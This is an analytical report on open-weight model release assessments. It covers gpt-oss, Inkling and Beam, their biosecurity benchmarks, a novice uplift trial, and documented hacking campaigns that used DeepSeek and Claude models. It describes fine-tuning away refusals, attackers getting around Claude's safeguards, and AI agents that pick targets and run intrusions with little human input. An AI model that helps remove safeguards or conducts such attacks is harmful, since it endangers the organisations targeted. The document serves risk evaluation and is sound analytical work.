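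Wallace and colleagues may not have found gpt-oss's true maximum, in which case G is also too low, and the errors may not cancel out. More importantly, the bias that makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison also makes the existing open-weight models look less dangerous than they were. If a fine-tuned R1-0528 would have beaten the fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI had a better argument for releasing its own model, but the models already available posed a more serious risk than the comparison suggested. OpenAI didn't try to bring R1-0528 to its maximum, so its study can't show how close that model was to "High".

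Fine-tuning every comparator would have been expensive, and Wallace and colleagues say they did not have the capacity to do it. They could still have given all the models the same browser in their own tests. That would have removed one of the largest known differences in treatment, and it would have cost much less than retraining a model with 671 billion parameters.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

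METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an altered o4-mini. It also met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. The draft's preliminary results also came from o4-mini, so METR was initially reviewing a method that OpenAI had not yet applied to gpt-oss. OpenAI limited the scope of the review to suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days.

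METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI made several changes that affected the results:

- It corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on the new one.
- It added training on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so that the altered gpt-oss would have a better chance on the test where it was weakest.
- It described the imagined attacker's resources more clearly, and reported scores for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed.

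METR reports that OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight as fully implemented, including five of the six urgent ones. According to OpenAI's model card, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it declined to run all of its tests with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

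METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", and METR considered it only partially addressed. The criteria mattered because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all but one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, the exception being ProtocolQA. OpenAI answered that it uses a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered gpt-oss scored below o3, but not whether it scored below OpenAI's thresholds.

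METR's review improved the study, but it supports only limited conclusions. METR was asked the absolute question of whether an attacker could push gpt-oss past OpenAI's thresholds. It did not evaluate the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. None of its six urgent recommendations addressed the unequal treatment of R1-0528 and the other open-weight models. METR also notes that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker exclude some possibilities, such as a biology company that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for anyone to build on.

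METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper at OpenAI's request. It says the review did not change its conclusions.

### How much depended on R1-0528

OpenAI initially used R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison for gpt-oss. It added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. According to OpenAI's model card, comparison with these later models confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, and no single open model was consistently the best.

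One way to test R1-0528's importance is to leave it out and see how far gpt-oss's lead changes on OpenAI's four tests:

| Test | Lead over R1-0528 alone | Lead over the best of all three | Lead over the best without R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 7.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Long-form questions | −2.9 | −5.3 | −5.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

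Leaving out R1-0528 barely changes the comparison. It was the best of the three on both laboratory tests, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were close behind. Kimi K2 mattered more, because without it gpt-oss would have led by 7 points on tacit knowledge instead of 1. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier with R1-0528 as its only comparator, it would have had to explain leads of 4 to 7 points on three of the four tests. It could have pointed out that R1-0528 lacked a browser and fine-tuning, but a flat "no" to the relative question would have been harder to justify.

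R1-0528 was one of several models that set the baseline, except in SecureBio's tests, where it was the only open-weight model used for comparison. By August 2025, three Chinese models from different companies offered broadly similar biological knowledge, so withdrawing any one of them would have made little difference, even if that had been possible. OpenAI did not test Llama 3.1 405B or the original R1 alongside R1-0528, so the study can't show how much R1 had raised the baseline since 2024.

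The comparison also leaves out hardware. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, but OpenAI compressed them to about 61 gibibytes, small enough to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. R1-0528 needs around a dozen such chips. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone, and that how easy a model is to run or fine-tune could matter too. For someone with one chip, the realistic alternative to gpt-oss was a smaller model, such as one of the distilled versions of R1, and OpenAI reported no biology scores for those. The release may have increased that person's capabilities more than those of a well-equipped group that could already run R1-0528.

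## Release reports of 2026: Inkling and Beam compared with other open models

OpenAI had asked both whether gpt-oss could reach a fixed level of danger and whether it went beyond existing open-weight models. In 2026, two American companies relied mainly on the comparison with existing models. Thinking Machines Lab, which released Inkling on 15 July, and Reflection AI, which released Beam on 16 October, each concluded that its model added no material risk beyond that of models people could already download.

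### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active per token, and accepts text, images and audio. It was not the most capable open-weight model of its time. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, compared with 82.7% for GLM-5.2. A smaller model, Inkling-Small, followed on 30 July. Both Inkling models have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

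Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that because neither Inkling nor Beam was at the frontier, the release decisions depended mainly on whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company's internal tests covered weapons-related science, hacking and a broad set of harmful requests, as well as harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. In each area, the company found both models in line with other open-weight models.

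Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model.

Thinking Machines says the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models "or, where relevant", no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The company doesn't say which tester reached which finding. For FAR.AI's work on weapons, a finding about capability would be much more reassuring than one about safeguards, because people can remove the safeguards.

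To address that possibility, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no "new uplift" and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

This is a milder attack than OpenAI's, which also added a web browser and specialist biology training. The lack of biology training may not matter much, since that training raised gpt-oss's scores only slightly. Browsing helped more on one test, but Thinking Machines doesn't say whether its altered models could browse.

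The bigger problem is that Thinking Machines published no scores for its dangerous-capability tests and didn't name the models it used for comparison. It reported no trial with human participants, so "no new uplift" can only mean that the altered models did no better on tests than other models. It also didn't say how much added risk would be material. Readers can't check the comparison, even though publishing a few percentages would have revealed nothing hazardous.

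*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) later filled part of this gap by comparing Beam with Inkling. Inkling scored 55.5% on a virology test, just below GLM-5.2's 56.4%, and both models succeeded on every attempt at a DNA-design task. GLM-5.2 had come out in June, so on these tests Inkling did no better than a model people could already download. These scores come from the released version of Inkling, so they can't confirm the finding about the altered version.

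Reflection's results give more mixed support to the claim about safeguards. Inkling refused or deflected 63.5% of harmful requests about biological weapons, compared with 57.0% for GLM-5.2 and 78.1% for gpt-oss-120b. Whether Inkling's safeguards were weaker than those of existing open models therefore depends on the model used for comparison.

### The other factors Thinking Machines weighed

Thinking Machines called it "important but not sufficient" to show that a model was no more capable of harm than the most dangerous models already available. It also considered whether Inkling could make harmful capability meaningfully easier to use because it handles several media, can be customized or is accessible. OpenAI had judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss by test scores alone.

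Accessibility matters most for Inkling-Small because someone with two Nvidia H200 chips could get roughly the ability of the larger Inkling. At 4-bit precision, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory, or eight H200s. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 180 gigabytes, or two H200s, for the smaller model. Yet Inkling-Small scored higher than Inkling on several general tests, including SWE-bench Verified (80.2% against 77.6%).

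The company argues that neither model meaningfully broadens access, because people can already download models of comparable or greater strength. For general ability, at least, this is also true for people whose hardware can't run much larger models. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, was already available, and it and Inkling-Small both scored 40% overall on one general index.

The evidence on audio is less reassuring. Among the other open-weight models in the Inkling-Small comparison, only MiMo V2.5 has audio scores, and Inkling-Small beat it on all three tests, including one by 54.9% to 30.4%. Inkling may therefore have advanced what open-weight models could do with speech and sound. But it produces only text, so it can't imitate someone's voice on the telephone, and listening seems unlikely to be decisive in any serious weapons task. Image input is more plausibly useful, since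 a novice could photograph a failed experiment, but Kimi K2.6 was already available and outscored Inkling on a test of image understanding, 79.0% to 73.5%.

The fine-tuning study shows what happened when the company removed refusals, but not whether Inkling is easier than other open models to customize for a harmful purpose.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that its framework is high-level and not a complete release standard. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify wider access, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or what change in capability should pause a release. It expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier, where it could no longer compare them with stronger open models.

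### Reflection's "Limited" rating

Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection released the weights in October (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*) and published its technical report in November. Outsiders could therefore examine the full safety assessment only after the release could no longer be reversed.

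Reflection's Open Safety Framework rates a model partly by comparing it with other open models. A model is "Limited" in a category if it causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and "no material expansion of the threat landscape relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection rated Beam Limited in all four categories: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, which covers models that evade oversight or resist correction.

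The definition gives no threshold for "material" and no criteria for "comparable". If comparable models are those of about equal capability, nearly every model will be rated Limited, because it can't be far ahead of its equals. Reflection made a broader comparison, testing Beam on biology against 12 open-weight models, including several that were stronger overall. This baseline makes sense when attackers can run whichever model they like.

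Reflection's highest rating for hacking, "Critical", is also relative. It applies to a model that contributes decisively to a catastrophic attack, or to a broad weakening of cyber defences, in a way that existing open models and frontier models without robust safeguards could not. Under a literal reading, a model that could help to shut down a power grid would not be Critical if someone could do the same with GLM-5.3. OpenAI's "High" level is an absolute threshold and has no such exception.

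For loss of control, Critical means that operators can no longer reliably observe, steer or stop the model. That standard doesn't depend on a comparison with other models, so the framework is only partly relative.

Other developers continued to use thresholds in 2026. A day before Reflection released Beam's weights, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) justifies the release on the grounds that the model met the thresholds for the most severe risks in the company's own framework. The post does not compare the model's risks with those of other open models. Such a comparison would have been awkward because Meta was promoting the model as the most capable from the United States.

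Reflection faced a similar tension in its technical report, which describes Beam as advancing the "Western open-weight frontier" but concludes that the model adds no material risk to the open-weight field. Both claims can be true only because the leading Chinese models were stronger. For judging misuse, comparing Beam with all open-weight models is the right approach, because where the developer is based makes little difference to a person choosing what to download.

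### Beam's biology scores

*Beam Model Technical Report* compared Beam with 12 models: Muse Glimmer, gpt-oss-120b, Inkling, Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max and three versions of DeepSeek V4 (Pro, Flash and V4.1 Flash). Neither Llama 3.1 405B nor DeepSeek-R1 is among them. The oldest is gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025.

Reflection ran each test three times on every model. The human figures in the table are at or above a typical expert's score, although the experts often answered only questions in their own field.

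| Test | Size | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Best other model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 questions | 48.5% | 8th | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 questions | 37.9% | 8th | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 questions | 52.0% | 3rd, tied | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 questions | 61.0% | 1st | GLM-5.2, 60.7% | 31% |
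| Designing DNA fragments | 10 tasks | 82.1% | 11th | Three models, 100% | – |
| Evading DNA-order screening | 10 tasks | 27.9% | 11th | Kimi K3, 46.2% | – |

Beam came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons, but it led by only one correct answer. Over three runs of the 100-question test, Beam answered 183 of 300 questions correctly, GLM-5.2 answered 182, and three models tied for third with 180 each. A different set of questions could easily reorder all five. The result supports Reflection's view that Beam falls within the range of existing models.

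Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, well above the human reference of 31%. Guessing can't explain this, because a model had to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Beam's Limited rating therefore means that it added little to a group of models that already outscored typical experts on written questions about dangerous pathogens, and the rating doesn't show that the group is safe.

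Beam's low ranks on the two DNA tasks are weaker evidence of low capability. It solved all ten design tasks at least once in three attempts. On screening evasion, it averaged 27.9%, but counting only the best of three attempts at each task raises its average to 51.6% and puts it fifth. Someone expert enough to recognise the best attempt could benefit from that, but a novice probably couldn't.

Reflection's choice of judges for World-Class Biology and screening evasion is also questionable. It used a jury of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, all of which it was also comparing with Beam. Kimi K3, a successor to Kimi K2.6, came first on both tests. Models may give higher scores to answers like their own, so a jury from outside the comparison would have been better.

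In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, R1-0528 scored 26.7% on a SecureBio test of rare expert knowledge. SecureBio also wrote World-Class Biology, which tests the same kind of knowledge. If the test in OpenAI's study was an earlier version of it, the best open-weight score rose by about 21 points in little more than a year. This is a rough indication at best, because the questions and scoring may have changed. Including R1 or Llama in Reflection's tests would have allowed a direct comparison, but Reflection aimed to compare Beam with what attackers would use in late 2026.

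### Safeguards that users can remove

Reflection's safety chapter reports no tests of Beam after fine-tuning or with its refusals removed. This is a serious omission for an open-weight model, particularly one that Reflection recommends as a base for fine-tuning. About three months earlier, Thinking Machines had written that developers can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard once the weights are public.

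The omission matters more for Beam than for most of the models it was compared with, because Beam refuses more often. On a SecureBio benchmark of 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, but none of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%. Reflection used results like these to support its Limited rating. They are relevant to misuse by someone who runs Beam as released, but provide little evidence about misuse by someone who retrains it.

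Refusals may also have lowered Beam's capability scores. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of questions, and leaving those out raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Reflection counted refusals as wrong answers and did not report how many there were. If Beam refused 4.9% of those questions too, it answered about 64% of the rest correctly. Beam would still not be far ahead of GLM-5.2, but questions about dangerous pathogens may well prompt more refusals than general biology questions do.

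Reflection's chemistry test avoids this problem because it measures which of four answers the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Beam scored 62.4% on the test's 408 questions, while GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%. This is better evidence that Beam lagged behind other open models, though the test covers knowledge related to chemical weapons rather than the ability to make or use them.

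Reflection tested Beam's hacking ability on 50 private challenges from the security company Irregular. The two strongest models solved 31. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard ones but none at expert level. Overall, it did better than any other Western open model and worse than the leading Chinese ones. Reflection acknowledged that it had not tuned its agent software for hacking and that better software could raise the scores substantially.

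In Irregular's own evaluation, Beam's average success rates ranged from 43% to 60% across categories of individual tasks, but it completed none of the long attack scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially change the threat. That qualification matters because users can change both the model and the software around it.

### Beam's trial with 20 novices

Reflection also ran a human trial. Its control group used an open-weight model, Kimi K3, whereas the control teams in Meta's trial for Llama 3.1 405B had used the internet. Reflection recruited people with no background in science or engineering and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Reflection excluded one more participant, who dropped out, from the analysis.

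Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory. They could rely only on their assigned model. Nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection chose this virus because scientists had already reconstructed it and published papers describing the work.

An expert graded each plan on 14 weighted criteria. Most of the score reflected which criteria the plan met, and the rest reflected how far it progressed through the necessary stages. The designers left several key elements out of the criteria so that the grading scheme wouldn't reveal dangerous information.

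| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |

One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score of roughly 66. The only other Kimi user above zero therefore scored around 10, and the only Beam user above zero scored about 4. Without the top scorer, the Kimi group's mean would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1.

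Reflection saw "a slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam, while acknowledging that the result was not statistically significant. A simple calculation shows how little the trial can say about the difference. Three of the 20 participants scored above zero. If the choice of model made no difference, those three would be spread between the groups by chance:

| Nonzero scores in the Beam group | Nonzero scores in the Kimi group | Number of ways | Probability |
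|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 120 | 10.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 450 | 39.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 450 | 39.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 120 | 10.5% |

Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. The observed split, one against two, is the most even split possible for three people, so the sum includes every possible outcome and the two-sided p-value is 1.0. The difference in means isn't significant either, since randomly reassigning the 20 scores to the two groups produces a gap of at least 6.2 points about 47% of the time.

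The Beam group had one nonzero score, so the Kimi group would have needed seven for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in Fisher's test. A 95% interval for the difference in the share of nonzero scores runs from about 42 percentage points lower with Beam to 24 points higher. The trial is therefore compatible with Beam being either considerably less or considerably more helpful than Kimi K3.

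Even a clear difference between the two models would have been hard to interpret, because both kept their safety training. In Reflection's separate refusal tests, Beam refused or deflected 83.3% of harmful requests about biological weapons, and Kimi K3 refused or deflected 63.0%. If Beam gave users less help because it refused more often, its apparent safety advantage would disappear once someone retrained it to stop refusing. Reflection doesn't report how often either model refused during the trial.

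### Whether the trial shows no material uplift

Reflection concluded from this trial that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But the trial compared one model with another and had no group with internet search alone, so it can't measure either model's uplift over search. Two models that help equally could both add a great deal to what people achieve with a search engine, or both add nothing.

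A reasonable argument supports Reflection's side. Scores can't go below zero, so a model's uplift over search can't exceed the score people achieve with the model. Since 17 of 20 people scored zero, neither model could have helped most of them in any way the criteria measured. The zeros are also evidence that a model's knowledge doesn't pass easily to its user. Kimi K3 scored 60% on the pathogen test, nearly twice the human reference, but eight of its ten users scored zero in five hours.

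But ten people per group are too few to rule out a substantial effect. With one nonzero score in ten, the true share could plausibly be as high as 45%, and with two in ten, as high as 56%. The many zeros also make the task a poor measure of smaller gains, because a plan could improve considerably and still score zero if it met none of the criteria. More time might also have changed the result. Some participants in the 2026 trial of computer-based biology tasks had up to 13 hours.

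The participant who scored 56 is the biggest difficulty for Reflection's conclusion. Reflection correctly treats this score as a statistical outlier that makes the averages unreliable, but when a weapon could start a pandemic, a rare success matters more than the typical result. Kimi K3 gave one novice in ten a large amount of help with the plan if that person would have scored zero with a search engine, but no help if they would have scored 56 anyway. An internet-only group would have shown how often novices reach such scores without a model, though not what this one person would have done.

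The trial found no sign that Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did, but it was too small to rule this out. Reflection comes closer to this conclusion in its formal rating, where it says the trial showed no gain over a comparable open model. It also treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. The benchmarks support the rating better than the trial does.

### An open model as the control condition

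Using an open-weight model as the control is a good way to measure marginal risk because it directly tests what a release would change for someone who already has a capable model. Meta's design could not do this. Kimi K3 was a sensible control for studying an attacker who picks the strongest option, since it came first on three of Reflection's six biology tests. British and American government tests had also already shown that it could attack a small company network.

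However, a new model looks less risky when it is compared with a strong one. Someone who has never used Kimi K3, or lacks the hardware to run it, may be choosing between Beam and a search engine. Reflection also barred both groups from using web search, which a real attacker would have alongside a model. This may have lowered both groups' scores, possibly more for the group whose model left more gaps for search to fill.

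A trial with three groups would answer both questions. One group would have internet search, another search and Kimi K3, and the third search and Beam. The difference between the first two groups would show how much uplift was already available, and the difference between the last two would show how much Beam added. A worst-case estimate would require removing both models' refusals. The task would also have to be easy enough, or the scoring fine-grained enough, that most participants did not score zero.

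Such a trial would be expensive. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 20% one. Reflection had 20 participants. It says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. These trials could test practical skills that no written plan can capture.

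## Recorded misuse of downloaded models

If open-weight models have raised the misuse baseline, the change should eventually show up in real attacks. In 2026, security companies documented a series of hacking campaigns that used open-weight models, mostly DeepSeek's. The companies have not publicly linked any of these campaigns to Llama 3.1 405B or R1. For most of the campaigns, it is also unclear whether the attackers downloaded a model or used it through an online service. These hacking cases provide no evidence about biological or chemical weapons.

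### Attacks involving DeepSeek's models

The most detailed evidence comes from two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose research team is called Unit 42. CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays the findings from the magazine WIRED. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a larger campaign by a group the company calls Vapor Panda. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has followed Chinese state-affiliated groups more broadly.

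| Attackers | Models | What they did | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek, with Qwen and others set up alongside it | Stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven more | Unit 42, from the hacker's own files |
| Spanish- and English-speaking group | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Compromised at least 15 organisations, targeting Argentine health care | CrowdStrike, from the group's exposed servers |
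| Chinese-speaking group | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia | CrowdStrike, from the group's exposed servers |
| Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek, with a second commercial model | Targeted more than 200 organisations | CrowdStrike, from recovered transcripts |
| Huapi | Probably DeepSeek | Attacked a Taiwanese company's email system | TeamT5, which was unsure of the model |

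CrowdStrike's other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, had less skill but still broke into several targets, including Indonesian government domains.

Investigators can be fairly confident about which model was used when they have the attackers' own files, as Unit 42 and CrowdStrike did. Identifying the attackers is harder. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer cited a government or victim confirming the Vapor Panda findings. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, according to a Bloomberg article that Deccan Chronicle republished as *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). CybersecAsia reports a firmer finding about another group, Grimfengxi, which used DeepSeek to generate code for exploiting software flaws. Most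 of these investigators sell protection against hacking, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming cases.

### Hosted service or downloaded weights

People can use DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's own service, through another company that hosts the weights, or on their own machines. An attack through DeepSeek's service would have been possible even if DeepSeek had never published the weights. Such an attack is therefore evidence about the dangers of a cheap model with weak safeguards, not about the dangers of releasing weights that can't be withdrawn.

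Hosted access seems more likely in the Unit 42 case. Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the hacker's exposed files included API keys, which programs use to log in to online services, but some or all of the keys may have been for other models. CrowdStrike's summary of the Vapor Panda campaign refers to DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM", which also suggests a paid service. Bot Mutiny's account of the four groups calls DeepSeek's models open-weight, which describes how DeepSeek publishes them, not how the attackers ran them.

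Criminals have reasons to run models themselves. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) treats self-hosted open models as one way they obtain AI, alongside commercial models and informal services. In June, Roye Bass, a ransomware analyst, warned in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that attackers could download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts, so they would no longer need to buy stolen API keys or purpose-built criminal chatbots. He was not reporting an actual attack.

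Lawfare similarly argues that a hacker with little apparent skill, who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in a real attack, could now achieve the same automation with Qwen 3.6 running on a local machine. That may well be right, but both models used in the recorded attack were closed. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 are stronger evidence of capability because they worked on real software. However, they were a controlled demonstration and had no victims.

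Investigators named the DeepSeek versions V4 Pro and DeepSeek Chat, not R1. Some cases recorded only as "DeepSeek" could involve R1, but by mid-2026 attackers had newer models available. Traces of R1 are more likely to turn up in older malware. Arctic Wolf, another security company, found more than 22,000 files between February 2025 and February 2026 that triggered its rules for detecting AI-related malware, and some of them contained traces of DeepSeek. The period began just after R1 came out, but the traces could come from R1, V3 or a later model. A file can also be in a malware collection without having been used in an attack.

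### What the models added

Incident reports show which parts of an attack the model carried out and which a person did, but they can't measure uplift because they have no control condition.

In Unit 42's case, the hacker used an open-source program called Hermes Agent to give DeepSeek tools, and sent it instructions over Telegram. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes how, after a single instruction, the agent compared possible software flaws and chose a new target on its own. Its fully automated attacks failed. Cybersecurity Dive reports one unsuccessful attempt on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. All the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work, so DeepSeek may have saved time in finding targets but did not by itself make the successful attacks possible.

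*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes how the group Vapor Panda used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a main AI agent directs others, to attack many organisations at once over 11 days. A human operator stepped in at decision points while the agents did most of the work. The agents used known techniques but issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a historical limit of around 40 for a person at a keyboard.

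It is much less clear how many of these attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that intruders were active inside nine organisations, fewer than one in twenty of those targeted. Trent also cites comments to the press that about 70% of targets, which would be around 140, showed confirmed or "moderate-confidence" evidence of intrusion. That figure must be based on a much looser standard, so the nine confirmed cases are the safer number.

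TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving mundane tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. This is consistent with AI having a large effect, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from other things that could have changed over the same period, such as the groups' budgets, their orders from the government or TeamT5's ability to detect attacks.

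The four groups CrowdStrike described also gained speed and volume more than new abilities. Adam Meyers, a senior executive at the company, told WIRED that they used no new exploits and relied on common, preventable security lapses. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, so even attackers who could get DeepSeek often chose a closed model and worked around its safeguards. Some combined several models because their restrictions differed. Deepwatch describes a similar combination in what it considers a Chinese state operation, with DeepSeek V4 Pro doing the reasoning and Claude Code carrying out commands. It is hard to tell how much the open model contributes to such an attack.

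The attackers' choices still help decide what the baseline should be. CybersecAsia reports TeamT5's view that hackers preferred DeepSeek because Western models took considerably more effort to bypass. TeamT5 considered Kimi K3 more capable but too costly to use widely. The attackers CrowdStrike studied also used older models in almost all cases. Comparing a new release with the strongest open-weight model may therefore overstate the capability of the models many attackers use, though a well-funded group could afford the strongest one.

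### The monitoring blind spot

A company that runs its own model can see what customers ask it to do. In early 2025, Google used this information to identify hackers from more than 20 countries who were using its closed Gemini models, mostly as a research assistant. The Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter that Google could close the accounts it linked to misuse, but that nobody can track or stop misuse of open-weight models such as R1 in this way. The Center expected untraceable misuse to follow, but its newsletter did not report an attack that used R1.

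When people run a downloaded model on their own computer, any log stays there. Investigators may find the malware or phishing email, but they often can't tell which model produced it, or whether a model was involved. Companies that host open-weight models could check for abuse, as could DeepSeek on its own service, so part of the gap in the evidence may come from companies that don't look or don't publish what they find.

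A small number of recorded cases is weak evidence of little misuse. Suppose investigators have a 1% chance of identifying the model in any attack that uses a private copy. After 50 such attacks, there would still be about a 60% chance of having no recorded case. If investigators identified the model 10% of the time, that chance would fall to about 0.5%. Both identification rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one, but it is probably low for downloaded models.

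The known cases suggest that discovering misuse depends heavily on luck. Unit 42 got its detailed view because the hacker's AI agent accidentally opened a file server in its own home directory. All four groups in CrowdStrike's study left their AI infrastructure openly accessible on web servers, and Vapor Panda's control system sometimes exposed its files. The detailed evidence on all six attackers therefore came from their own mistakes, and more careful attackers are probably missing from the record. Two of CrowdStrike's four groups were fairly sophisticated, so this carelessness isn't limited to amateurs.

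The blind spot also distorts comparisons between open and closed models, because providers of closed models can find abuse by searching their own records, while investigators find private use of open models mostly by accident. Even if most recorded attacks involved closed models, that would not show that attackers prefer them. It would also not show that many attacks with open models are hidden, since there may be few records because there were few attacks. In June, Axios reported that many AI-generated exploits and malware samples found in real use were not very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use language models on a massive scale.

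### Lambert's reconsideration after October 2026

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn 2026 that the danger of hacking with open models had been exaggerated. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview had leaked. He expected more security incidents, but he thought existing problems would accelerate rather than risk suddenly jumping.

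Lambert's main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered the first open-weight model to reach Mythos's level. Z.ai had planned to delay releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). More than a month after people could download it, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that warnings of unprecedented harm from current open-weight models were in effect falsifiable predictions, and that they were likely to be wrong.

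A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". The best-known, PHP2Shell, was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) cites an estimate that they affected more than 70% of the internet, and reports that attackers were exploiting them before the official fix came out. A security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers left it unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

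Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had warned, in reasonable terms, of a new period of instability. He still objected to claims that a leak of Mythos would have been an "actual disaster", and said his own view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance between attack and defence.

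The known link between PHP2Shell and AI involves closed models. Silcock reports that two security teams found the flaws and built exploits with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4. Attackers seem to have gotten a head start from leaks. The PHP Foundation blamed one company for releasing a video of the exploit and another for publishing fixes six hours early. Once such information is public, an attacker could use an open-weight model to build an exploit, and Epoch AI's Firefox test shows that GLM-5.3 can do this kind of work. This makes it plausible that the attackers used open models, but it is not evidence that they did.

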